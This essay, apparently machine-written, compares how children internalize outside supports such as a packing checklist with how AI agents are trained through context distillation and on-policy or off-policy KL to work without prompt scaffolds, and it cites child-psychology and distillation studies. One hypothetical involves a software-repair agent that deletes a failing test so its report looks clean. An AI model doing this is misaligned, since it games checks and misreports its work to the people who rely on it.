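# How Child Development Differs from Training AI Agents to Work Without Their Scaffolds

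## The argument that coherence moves from scaffold to learner

In developmental psychology, scaffolding is help that lets a child do something they could not reliably do alone, and that the helper withdraws as the child improves. AI developers use the same word for the prompts, instruction files and checking programs they build around a language model so that it can finish long tasks. Both kinds of help sometimes become unnecessary, as when a child stops needing reminders or developers train a model to work without some of its instructions. One argument drawn from this similarity is that much of an adult's steadiness began as structure other people supplied, so the steadiness developers now supply to AI agents should, with enough training, become part of the models.

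For AI safety, it matters whether a model's steadiness comes from its scaffold or from its weights (the numbers that determine its outputs). A developer can read a list of instructions and rewrite it in a minute, but whatever training has put into the weights is much harder to inspect and stays with the model wherever it is used. If a model came to have steady aims as well as steady habits, people would also want to know what those aims were.

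### A school bag and a software fault

A father might tape a checklist to the front door for his forgetful seven-year-old daughter: reading book, lunch, water bottle, and swimming kit on Thursdays. She packs correctly most mornings with the list, but not without it. The list is a scaffold, meaning outside structure that helps a learner do what they could not reliably do alone. By spring the list has fallen off the door, and she still packs correctly.

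That change is internalization, meaning that she now does on her own what she first did with the scaffold. It doesn't imply that she understands or endorses what she does. She may have no idea why the water bottle matters, and she may resent carrying it.

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next action. Suppose a company uses an agent to repair software faults, and the agent's prompt (the text the model receives at the start) includes a checklist telling it to reproduce the fault, change the code, run all the tests, and report any that still fail. The agent rarely skips the tests when it has the checklist, but often does when it doesn't. The company would like the model to run the tests even without the checklist. One way to do this is distillation, in which a student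 model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which may be the same model with more help. In context distillation, the teacher's prompt includes the checklist, and the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs without having the checklist in its own prompt.

So far both stories are about reliability. Coherence is something wider, the degree to which behavior across occasions fits one stable set of aims, and a single well-packed bag is hardly evidence of it either way. Imagine that the agent runs every test on Monday and on Tuesday deletes a failing test so that its report looks clean. If the aim is working software, the two days do not fit together. (One could name an aim that fits both, looking good in the report, and then the agent is coherent after all, though hardly as the company hoped. A coherent agent need not be a good one.)

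### What psychology adds to the example

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that many higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within one person. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child who first counts out loud with an adult's guidance and later counts in her head without it. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in between. Adults encourage the child, direct her attention, explain things and suggest plans. She turns this talk into private speech, which she says aloud but addresses to herself. The girl with the school bag, for example, would at some point in the winter stand at the door muttering "book, lunch, bottle". Private speech grows shorter and quieter until it becomes inner speech. By then the child has something like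 an internal model of the helper, which can supply the guidance when the helper is away.

Colas and colleagues want to build agents along these lines, which would set their own goals and learn to give themselves the kind of feedback that others once gave them. Their paper and the one by Kovač and colleagues both apply Vygotsky's theory to AI, and neither tests it on children, so they can support a claim about childhood only with a respected theory, not with measurements.

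The muttering suggests that "internalize" could mean two things. The girl might carry the list in her head and consult it, or she might have formed a habit that involves no list. A trained model could likewise write the checklist into its reasoning before it starts work, or it could run the tests without writing the list out. Usually, nobody could tell the difference from the results. It could show in an unusual situation where an item on the list makes no sense, because a learner who still has the list in view can notice the problem. This last point is an inference and might be wrong for either kind of learner.

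The modern sense of scaffolding comes from *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), in which the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped three- to five-year-olds build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor simplified the task and pointed out what mattered, but also won the children's interest, kept them at it and managed their frustration. A list on a door does only a little of this, and the father does the rest. He reads the list with her in September, only points at it in November, and is visibly pleased when she remembers the swimming kit by herself. In Kovač and colleagues' summary of Bruner, a caretaker gradually helps less and demands more. The agent's checklist is text in a prompt, and no part of it corresponds to the father's pleasure at her progress.

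### The five steps

Colas and colleagues reason from children to machines about mental skills and cultural norms. The argument about coherence is a reconstruction in the same spirit:

1. Outside supports produce much of adult human coherence.
2. Children internalize some of these supports and stay more coherent when the supports are absent.
3. Scaffolds make AI agents more coherent.
4. Training can make a model act without a scaffold as it did with one.
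5. So coherence will come to reside in the model.

Premise 1 sounds right. Adults keep their promises partly because of contracts, deadlines and coworkers who ask about their progress. Colas and colleagues add the slower influence of a shared culture, whose stories teach people what to value and what to expect of each other. But "produce" can mean two things here. Outside supports may have built a person's coherence years ago, or they may be maintaining it now. Someone who keeps appointments only because a phone buzzes still depends on the phone for part of their coherence.

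The choice between the two readings matters because the more adults still rely on calendars and colleagues for their coherence, the less of it they have internalized, and the weaker the human precedent for the conclusion. People may internalize some of their supports and rely on the rest for life, a possibility that the word "some" in premise 2 allows. If so, the analogy suggests that models would absorb some scaffolds and continue to need others.

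Premise 2 also extends Vygotsky's theory further than the counting example supports. Counting in one's head is a skill, whereas staying coherent when nobody is watching involves wanting roughly the same things on different days. A child could become excellent at mental arithmetic, or at packing bags, without becoming any more consistent in what they want.

### How much outside setups still matter

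Recent evidence bears indirectly on premise 3, which is about AI agents as they are now. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which agents must explore, work out the goal and plan. Human testers can solve every game (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures and a wider gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.5% against 49.8%. For each model, only the software around it differed between the two scores.

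ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the previous Astra model, describes the two setups. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The previous Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, so the choice of effort made little difference to the score.

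OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the setup kept the model's reasoning and summarized its history. The official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. That setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long.

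These scores measure performance, but premise 3 is about coherence. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people needed. An agent could play every game efficiently and still pursue conflicting aims in its work from one day to the next. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at "employing coherent strategies", but this is the company's own description of how the model played, and coherence in that sense means sticking to a plan within a game. To measure coherence in the wider sense, researchers have to compare an agent's behavior across many separate occasions. Mowshowitz offers only an impression from use, but he found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, struggled to tell what its user wanted and commonly drifted beyond the task.

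The adapted setup is also more like a notebook than a father's checklist, because it mostly gives the model its own earlier thinking. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn the games this way. They test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then record the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that persist when the model's working context resets. Their weights are not trained on the test games, so the agents learn about each game only through the context and the files.

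It seems to follow that training in advance cannot replace this sort of scaffold, since the files hold facts about a game the model has never encountered, though training could well improve how the model keeps notes. Likewise, the girl can internalize "swimming kit on Thursdays", but somebody has to tell her when the pool is shut this week. Premise 4 therefore applies to scaffolds that carry routines, but not to scaffolds that supply new information.

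On the standard setup, the score rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be because the model had begun to do the adapter's work by itself, but a model that had only become better at puzzles would show the same rise.

### A premise that needs no child

Premise 4, that training can make a model act without a scaffold as it did with one, differs from the rest of the argument in that anyone with a model and a checklist can test it. The company with the repair agent runs the original model without the list, runs it again with the list, trains it, and then runs the trained model without the list. Write *b* for the success rate of the original model without the list, *s* for its rate with the list, and *t* for the trained model's rate without it. Then

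(*t* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*)

is the share of the list's benefit that survives when the list goes. Suppose the original model runs all the tests on 60% of jobs without the list and on 90% with it, and the trained model does so on 84% without it. Training has then kept 24 of the 30 points, or 80%.

The material for such training is often already available. The system that Frieder describes records the exact text of its agents' trajectories, which are the full records of their runs, including messages, actions and results. Developers can use these trajectories for distillation.

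The premise depends on the measured share, and no fact about how children differ from models can change that share, whether it is high or low. The example of the girl and her school bag is therefore irrelevant to this step. Much of the argument about whether machines "really" internalize anything could stop here, at least where "internalize" has the thin meaning given above.

Premises 3 and 4 lead to a modest conclusion without premises 1 and 2. If a list makes the agent steadier at some kind of job, and training preserves the list's effect, then the trained model will be steadier at that kind of job. People bring in the child to support stronger conclusions, and how much they rely on her depends on how strong those conclusions are.

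### Three readings of the conclusion

"Coherence will come to reside in the model" could mean that the model behaves reliably on a kind of task. For example, the repair agent would run the tests and report the failures whenever it fixes a fault, with or without the list. Measurements like the one above can settle whether this modest conclusion is true.

Coherence could also mean consistent conduct across tasks. The same model, asked to check a contract or book a trip, would review its work and report anything it left unfinished, even though its training included no checklists for contracts or trips. Evidence from software repair has some bearing on this claim about generalization but does not establish it. Child development lends the claim some support if children who take over one routine become more orderly in general. Vygotsky's theory suggests they might, but this would need to be tested.

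The phrase could instead mean that the model has stable aims of its own. An aim counts as the model's own here if it persists when the prompt no longer mentions it or gently discourages it, and if it guides the model's choice of means in situations its training never covered. A repair agent that aims to produce working software would object to a checklist with an instruction to skip the tests, while an agent that had only absorbed an earlier checklist might follow the new one without objecting.

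The argument is easy to misuse because the word "coherence" covers all of these. Someone can collect evidence of reliable conduct on one kind of task and then draw a conclusion about aims. With children this step feels natural, for a reason that does not automatically carry over to AI agents. Before anyone taped a list to the door, the girl already wanted lunch, wanted to avoid being the one child without a swimsuit, and probably wanted her father to be pleased. When her conduct becomes steadier, people rightly see a person with aims behind it, but the list may have contributed very little to those aims and only helped her act on them.

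### When a difference counts

Children and language models differ in many ways, but a difference weakens an argument by analogy from one to the other only if it involves something that helped the child learn. The girl's list is in green ink and the agent's is in a text file, but this difference is harmless because nobody thinks the ink helped her learn to pack. If she took the list over because remembering it by herself earned her father's approval, however, then approval is part of how she learned, and we have less reason to expect the same result from an agent that lacks anything like it.

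The ideal way to find out which features matter is to compare children who differ in them. If children of indifferent parents take over their checklists as fast as other children do, parental approval was incidental. Where such studies exist, they are more useful to this argument than reflection on what models are.

The test needs two refinements to be fair. First, the analogy can survive the loss of a feature if the target case contains a substitute that does the same job. Whether a training signal that rewards the agent for running its tests could substitute for approval depends on what approval does for the girl. Second, a feature can matter for one reading of the conclusion but not for another. The girl may not need a wish to seem grown-up to learn where the water bottle goes, but that wish may still be most of the reason she keeps packing properly in a week when both parents are away.

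The differences worth testing this way are those that plausibly help explain why she took over the list: how much she copied of what she was shown, who chose which parts, what she already wanted, how many mornings it took, and the fact that she could see the list while learning from it.

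## Copying whole trajectories

When the father packs the bag in September while his daughter watches, he does more than the list requires. He hums, puts the lunch box down on the stairs for a moment, and pats the bag twice before closing it. One might expect his daughter to copy the packing but not the humming, and a model trained on a recording of him to copy everything in it. If so, the two learn so differently that her success with the list is weak evidence about the model.

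### From a recorded run to an update

The simplest way to train an agent on recordings is supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the company with the repair agent has kept the trajectory of a job the agent did well with the checklist in its prompt. An engineer deletes only the checklist and any remark the agent makes about it, much as *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) deletes skill files from the records of real agents.

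A program splits the remaining text into tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. At each token the agent wrote, the student model gives a probability to that token, based on all the text before it. The loss is a number that grows as those probabilities shrink:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | all the text before it)

The sum runs over the *N* tokens that the agent wrote. The student also reads the prompt and the computer's replies, but these add nothing to the loss. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which covers agents that solve physics problems, excludes them with a mask, a row of ones and zeros with a one for each token of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers. Gradient training then uses the gradient of the loss to shift the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

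One update covers the agent's opening remark, its forty commands and its final report. Each prediction starts from the recorded text, so when the student predicts the twelfth command, the first eleven are always the teacher's. The student never has to continue from a bad command of its own during training.

A step's purpose doesn't affect how the formula weights its tokens. If the agent ran the tests and also needlessly listed the same folder twice, each token of the second listing counts as much as each token of the test command. With the checklist removed, the text may not even contain a reason for running the tests.

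Equal weight doesn't mean equal effect, though. A token to which the student already gave a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, while one at 0.2 adds 1.61. An update therefore mostly changes what the student would have been unlikely to write, which may or may not be what mattered. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, looked at this in small web-browsing agents. A larger model rewrote the faulty part of each failed run, and the researchers measured how improbable the small model found each portion of the rewriting. Most of the loss fell on the larger model's way of phrasing its reasoning. The actions that actually fixed the failure carried only a few percent of it. (When the teacher is the same model with a checklist, the difference in phrasing is presumably smaller.)

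Developers can mark which steps the student should learn from, or at least which it shouldn't. *SWE-Lego* (2026), on software repair, describes a program that searches the record for error messages and removes the steps that caused them from the loss, although the student still reads those steps. This improved results by more than 2 points. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) deliberately adds wrong turns to the training runs so that the agent can learn to recover from them, but leaves the wrong turns out of the loss. In both cases, someone had to write a rule for telling good steps from bad ones.

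### Distilling a context

A recording shows one choice per step. If the teacher would run the tests nine times in ten, the student sees a record in which it ran them or a record in which it didn't, and only many records together reveal the odds. Context distillation can use the teacher's probabilities directly. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

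KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

Here *v* runs over the possible next tokens. The KL is zero when the two sets are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation. Their context *C* was a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They trained the model to minimize

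KL(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*(*X*))

where *p*₀ is the original model with the conversations in view and *p* is the model in training, without them. The text *X* came from a large general corpus, so the student was not copying the teacher's runs at all.

Fine-tuning a model on the conversations themselves would have been simpler. Askell and colleagues use a list of numbers to explain how that differs from context distillation. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list has only learned that such lists are common, so it does not predict 64 without the list in its prompt. Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if the list were in its prompt. On many of their tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, though people who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

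In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong gave the teacher detailed instructions and, for some tasks, room to reason before answering. For eight-digit addition, the teacher worked through the sum step by step and the student learned to give only the result. On ten language tasks where the student saw no instructions, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student kept about 75% of the benefit of the instructions. Snell and colleagues compare the process to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit, which is an example of practice rather than imitation.

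In the addition experiment, the student copied the end of the trajectory but not the middle. Gradient training doesn't require whole trajectories, so developers who train on them have chosen to.

### One decision in numbers

Consider the moment just after the repair agent has changed the code. The teacher, with the checklist, gives "check" a probability of 0.9 and "skip" 0.1. The student, without it, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability:

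0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

Reverse KL weights each option by the student's:

0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.301 + 1.664 ≈ 1.36 nats

The totals are close, and both fall to zero if the student matches the teacher, but they differ widely in extreme cases. If the student's probability of checking drops to 0.001, forward KL rises to 5.89 nats and reverse KL to only 2.29. If the student's probability instead stays at 0.2 and the teacher's probability of skipping the check drops to 0.001, reverse KL rises to 5.03 nats and forward KL is only 1.60.

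So forward KL mainly penalizes a student for almost never doing something the teacher often does, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for often doing something the teacher almost never does. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) describes this difference as coverage versus concentration. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's recordings in effect minimizes forward KL, because over many recordings its loss averages out to the forward KL plus a constant that training can't change.

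The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student is too weak to match the teacher everywhere. For example, a teacher might begin half its repairs by reading the error log and the other half by reading the code. Forward KL tends to push a weak student to use both openings, perhaps with some muddled mixtures of the two, whereas reverse KL tends to let it settle on one opening and do that well. There are exceptions, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reverse KL can also make a student's choices more spread out in some conditions.

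### Why copied runs fail on long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. Its chance of finishing a 20-step job is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. The agent would need about 99.5% per step to finish nine jobs in ten.

This arithmetic applies to any agent, but off-policy training, which uses trajectories the teacher produced, adds another problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if a student makes an early mistake the teacher never makes, it will drift ever farther from the situations it saw in training. For example, if the student edits the wrong file at step four, no training trajectory shows how to continue from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake at step five.

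Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the teacher's path and gets every step wrong from then on. It will make about 2 wrong steps on average in a 20-step job and about 7 in a 40-step job, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps. A student that always recovered by the next step would average 0.2 and 0.4 wrong steps. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves the general result that the gap between the student's runs and the teacher's can grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

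Real agents don't quite fit these assumptions. They often repair their own mistakes after a failed test, so many errors aren't fatal. Errors also aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models do worse when they can still see their own earlier errors, and that they keep going for longer when the setup shows them only the most recent turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), that effect disappears when models reason before they answer. So the 36% figure is an illustration and a poor forecast for any particular agent.

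*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested the effect of task length on simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a dog, in tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Students trained on an expert's recordings fell behind markedly as tasks grew longer. The effect was weaker for students trained with DAgger, a 2011 method in which the expert says what to do in situations the student has reached. However, the results suggest that the main problem may be the student's inability to reproduce the expert's way of choosing at all, more than a shortage of recordings. A repair agent could be in that position if its checklist contained something it could not work out itself.

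### Training on the student's own runs

On-policy training uses trajectories the student itself produced. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined it with context distillation. The student attempts a task *x* without the context *c*. The teacher then reads the context, the task and the student's attempt *y*, and gives its own probabilities for every token along the way. Training minimizes the average, over the tokens of the student's attempts, of

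KL(student(· | *x*, *y* so far) ‖ teacher(· | *c*, *x*, *y* so far))

If the student steps toward a hole on its second move, the teacher's probabilities for the third move apply to the position the student is now in. The student therefore gets guidance in the situations its own mistakes produce. This is more like a father watching his daughter pack than a daughter watching her father, although he would comment on only one or two things and the teacher scores every token.

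Two of the tasks were small text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. Ye and colleagues withheld some of the rules. The context was a set of notes that a model had written about its earlier games, chosen as the best of 300 sets. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model with the notes in its prompt. Training took 50 steps, with 128 examples per batch. The last two rows of the table come from IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, which they used to check whether training had damaged other abilities.

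| | Original model | With the notes | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| IF-Eval, Frozen Lake model | 67.3% | – | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| IF-Eval, Sokoban model | 82.8% | – | 82.3% | 82.4% |

Without the notes, both students did better than the original model did with them. On Frozen Lake, the share of the notes' benefit that remained after training, (*t* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*), was 115% for the off-policy student and 127% for the on-policy one. A share above 100% means that training added something beyond the notes' benefit. Ye and colleagues suggest this was practice, since the students trained on games that the original model had never seen. Researchers who measure internalization this way should therefore also train a model on the same tasks without the scaffold, to see how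 much practice alone achieves.

The advantage of on-policy training over off-policy training is less certain. With 128 test games, the gap is only about four games on Frozen Lake and about three on Sokoban. Ye and colleagues also saved the model every two steps and reported whichever version did best on the test, which inflates both students' scores. With notes chosen at random, the Frozen Lake scores were 22.9% (±4 points) and 26.5% (±6.4 points). Their tests with 500 questions are more reliable, but the results are mixed. After distillation of a prompt for medical questions, one small model scored 76.3% with on-policy training and 71.0% with off-policy training. On a prompt for spotting harmful content, the same model's scores were nearly equal, at 83.1% and 83.3%.

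The comparison also changed two things together. The off-policy student learned from the teacher's runs with forward KL, and the on-policy student learned from its own runs with reverse KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied them separately and found that the direction of the KL had two to three times as much effect as the source of the runs on how spread out a student's choices became. That study didn't measure success, but it makes it harder to credit the gain to the student's own runs. Games also lasted at most five rounds, so errors had little time to compound. The results are good evidence that a small model can absorb a page of advice, but they are weak evidence that on-policy training keeps a 20-step job from failing.

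Absorbing the notes did little harm to instruction following. The Frozen Lake student lost 1.9 points with off-policy training and 0.6 with on-policy training, and the Sokoban students barely changed. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that showing distilled students their old context again lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 setups.

Training a student model on its own runs works poorly when most of those runs are wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a small model only on mathematics problems it often failed, using a larger teacher that had no extra context. Accuracy fell in all eight setups they counted, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points with a weaker student and easier problems. They suggest that a teacher reading a solution containing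 an error may continue the error rather than correct it. Their main test had only 30 problems, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Training on a student's own runs is also an awkward way to teach something the student rarely does, so some behaviors apparently have to be demonstrated. *UOPD* (2026) combines the two approaches for agents. It applies reverse KL to the student's actions that it keeps, and it replaces some of the others with the teacher's corrections, which the student learns by fine-tuning.

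### Children copy more than they need

Children also learn from demonstrations, and they often copy steps that do nothing to achieve the goal. Psychologists call this overimitation. In the experiment that started this line of research, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to operate a device, using both necessary and unnecessary actions. The chimpanzees left out the unnecessary actions when they could see how the device worked, but the children copied them.

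In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with familiar objects. In one task, a woman unclipped a plastic box, tapped the lid twice, and took out a toy duck. An experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Over five such tasks, 62% of the children copied at least one needless action. Children who watched the woman in person copied an average of 2.9 out of 5, and those who watched her on video copied 1.2. Older children copied more than younger ones, but only after a live demonstration.

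Psychologists disagree about why children copy needless actions. The causal account holds that when children see an adult do something deliberately, they believe the action helps, or at least that it probably has some purpose. Social accounts hold that children want to be like the demonstrator, or think the odd step is the proper way of doing things. Marsh and colleagues asked the children afterward how sensible or silly each action was. The children rated the needless actions as sillier than the necessary ones, and the actions they had copied as slightly sillier than those they had left out. These ratings are hard to reconcile with a belief that tapping a lid helps to open it. The causal account also has trouble explaining why copying increases with age, since older children should understand boxes better.

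Other evidence suggests that children's copying depends on who is present. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it stayed in the room.

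Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tried to remove the social pressure. Of the 89 five-year-olds in their study, 61 watched an adult get a marble out of a transparent box. The adult clapped, pushed a lever, tapped a rod on her palm, pressed a button and finally used the rod to fetch the marble. Only the last step helped get the marble out. Each child was then left alone in the room to fetch the marble in any way they liked. For some of the children, this adult had just torn up another person's picture, but these children copied her about as much as others copied a kinder adult. By the study's statistical estimate, children copied a given needless action 43.6% of the time, and 17.7% of the time after a second adult had fetched a marble directly.

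Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy without much thought, particularly actions that touch the box (55.8%, against 9.6% for actions that don't), and consider social reasons once they know of another way. Both accounts could then be partly right, perhaps to different degrees at different ages. The evidence supports this conclusion only partly, because their theory predicted that the adult's kindness would change the size of the drop in copying after the second demonstration, and it did not.

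Of the evidence here, the raw counts from this experiment come closest to testing whether children copy a whole demonstration. On their first try, only 4 of the 61 children reproduced all four needless actions, and 11 reproduced none. Forty-five pressed the button, but only 10 clapped. Thirty-five pushed the lever, but this is weak evidence of copying because half of the 28 children who saw no demonstration also pushed it.

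Adults overimitate too. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012), McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook found that adults copied on average 3.7 of 5 needless actions when both people they watched had performed them, but 1.0 when one of the two had worked efficiently. Another group saw three inefficient demonstrations and one efficient one, and copied around half of the needless actions. The experimenters then asked this group to check that the reward was inside a second box, which they said was for the next person. Believing the experiment was over, the participants performed almost none of the needless actions, so they had evidently known which steps mattered even while copying the others.

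People also drop copied steps without seeing a better method. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, the share of needless actions that children and adults performed on a puzzle box fell from 46% on the first attempt to 38% on the third.

In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) criticize researchers for relying heavily on puzzle boxes and usually recording only whether a child performed each action. A child who taps once gets the same score as one who taps three times like the demonstrator, and the order of actions often doesn't count. The fine-tuning loss is far stricter because it is computed on each token in its recorded position. "Copying everything" therefore describes a child much more loosely than it describes a model.

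### What remains of the contrast

Children copy some useless parts of a demonstration along with the useful ones, and plain fine-tuning on recordings trains a model on both equally. The two still differ in how much they copy and how exactly. Developers can reduce that difference by leaving steps out of the loss or by training on the student model's own runs.

The ability to stop copying may be a deeper difference between people and trained agents, but researchers have yet to test this. A child who sees the marble fetched directly will often change her method on the next try, and the adults with the second box could plainly do the task either way. Fine-tuning has no comparable stage for removing the pointless steps a model has learned, but a trained agent might still drop such a step when its prompt includes a shorter solution. Researchers could test this by training an agent on runs that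 all contain the same needless step, then showing it one run without the step.

It is also unclear whether copying so much helps children internalize anything. Each experiment with children lasted a single session, so the results cannot show whether the children who copied most are the ones who still follow a routine months later. The difference in copying is therefore a weak objection to the modest conclusion that a trained agent will keep running its tests without the list.

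Overimitation is a reason to be careful about inferring aims from copied behavior, in children as much as in models. A child may faithfully repeat a step she thinks is silly, so her repeating it doesn't show that she shares its purpose. She may still have her own aim in copying, such as being like the woman who demonstrated the step.

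## Who selects what is absorbed

The engineer who trains the repair agent decides which recorded runs go into the training set, and the model plays no part in that decision. The girl's father has less control. He can tape up the list and read it aloud, but she might or might not pay attention, and she might ask him for help with what goes in on Thursdays, accept the list as her own project, or refuse. Dividing her response into these four acts is only a convenience, but a training method could include something like one of them and nothing like the others.

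### Attending and asking

Infants select what to look at long before they can talk. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes that repeatedly opened to show a toy or nothing. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for one second. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability *p* of each outcome from the counts of earlier ones, and measured how surprising it was as −log₂ *p*, in bits. After ten toys in a row, for example, an eleventh toy has a probability of 11/12, or 0.13 bits, and an empty box has a probability of 1/12, or 3.58 bits.

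The infants tended to look away when an outcome was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when its probability was about 42% (about 1.25 bits of surprise). An increase of one standard deviation in squared surprise raised the chance of looking away by only about 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, the figure was 31% or 43%, depending on the version of the statistical model. Kidd and colleagues measured looking, so their results don't show whether the infants learned more from what they watched longest.

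Infants also only partly control what they look at. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, showed 12-month-olds scenes recorded by cameras on other infants' heads, with 10 to 15 objects in view on average. The infants looked selectively at objects that were prominent in the scene, regardless of whether a voice named the object or they already knew the word. A parent can make a toy prominent by holding it up, so parents do some of this selecting.

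Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014), in *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, tested whether an infant's choice affects learning. An experimenter held up two unfamiliar objects until a 16-month-old pointed at one, then demonstrated a use for either that object or the other one. Ten minutes later, the 16 infants reproduced 40.6% of the actions they had seen on chosen objects (13 actions) and 12.5% of those on unchosen objects (4 actions), although they had watched both kinds of demonstration almost continuously.

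The infants may have learned less about the unchosen objects because the experimenter had ignored their pointing. A second experiment therefore compared 17 infants who always got a demonstration on the object they chose with 17 who saw one object at a time and had no choice. The first group reproduced 26.0% of the actions and the second 12.2%. This suggests that responding to the pointing helped, but the evidence is weak because the test was one-sided (*p* = 0.039), and a two-sided test would not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Begus and colleagues also leave open whether choosing itself helped or the infants simply pointed at what already interested them.

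To ask for help at the right time, a child has to notice that she doesn't know something. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested this with 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes. On some trials a curtain kept the infant from seeing which box it was, and on the others the infant had to remember the box for 3 to 12 seconds before pointing to it. The researchers had taught half of the infants that they could turn to a parent for help instead of pointing.

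When the infants in this group did point, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% in the other group. They gave fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, as one would expect if they asked when they would otherwise have guessed wrong. Those who asked regularly did so more often after longer delays and when the curtain had hidden the toy. However, 14 of the 40 never asked. Infants in the other group occasionally looked toward their parents, but no more often on hard trials, so it seems adults had to show the infants that they could ask.

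Younger infants also seem to be selective about when and whom they ask. Gweon and Schulz found that when a toy fails, 16-month-olds will ask for help if they themselves seem more likely to be at fault, and try another toy if the toy does. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020), in *I don’t know but I know who to ask*, conclude that even 12-month-olds seek information from adults who have it.

### Accepting and refusing

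The girl could pack her bag correctly every day without accepting the list. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes willing compliance, in which children do what a parent asks because they want to, from coerced compliance, in which they do it to avoid a punishment or earn a reward. *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) similarly distinguishes committed compliance, in which a child eagerly takes up her mother's agenda, from situational compliance, in which she cooperates without much commitment.

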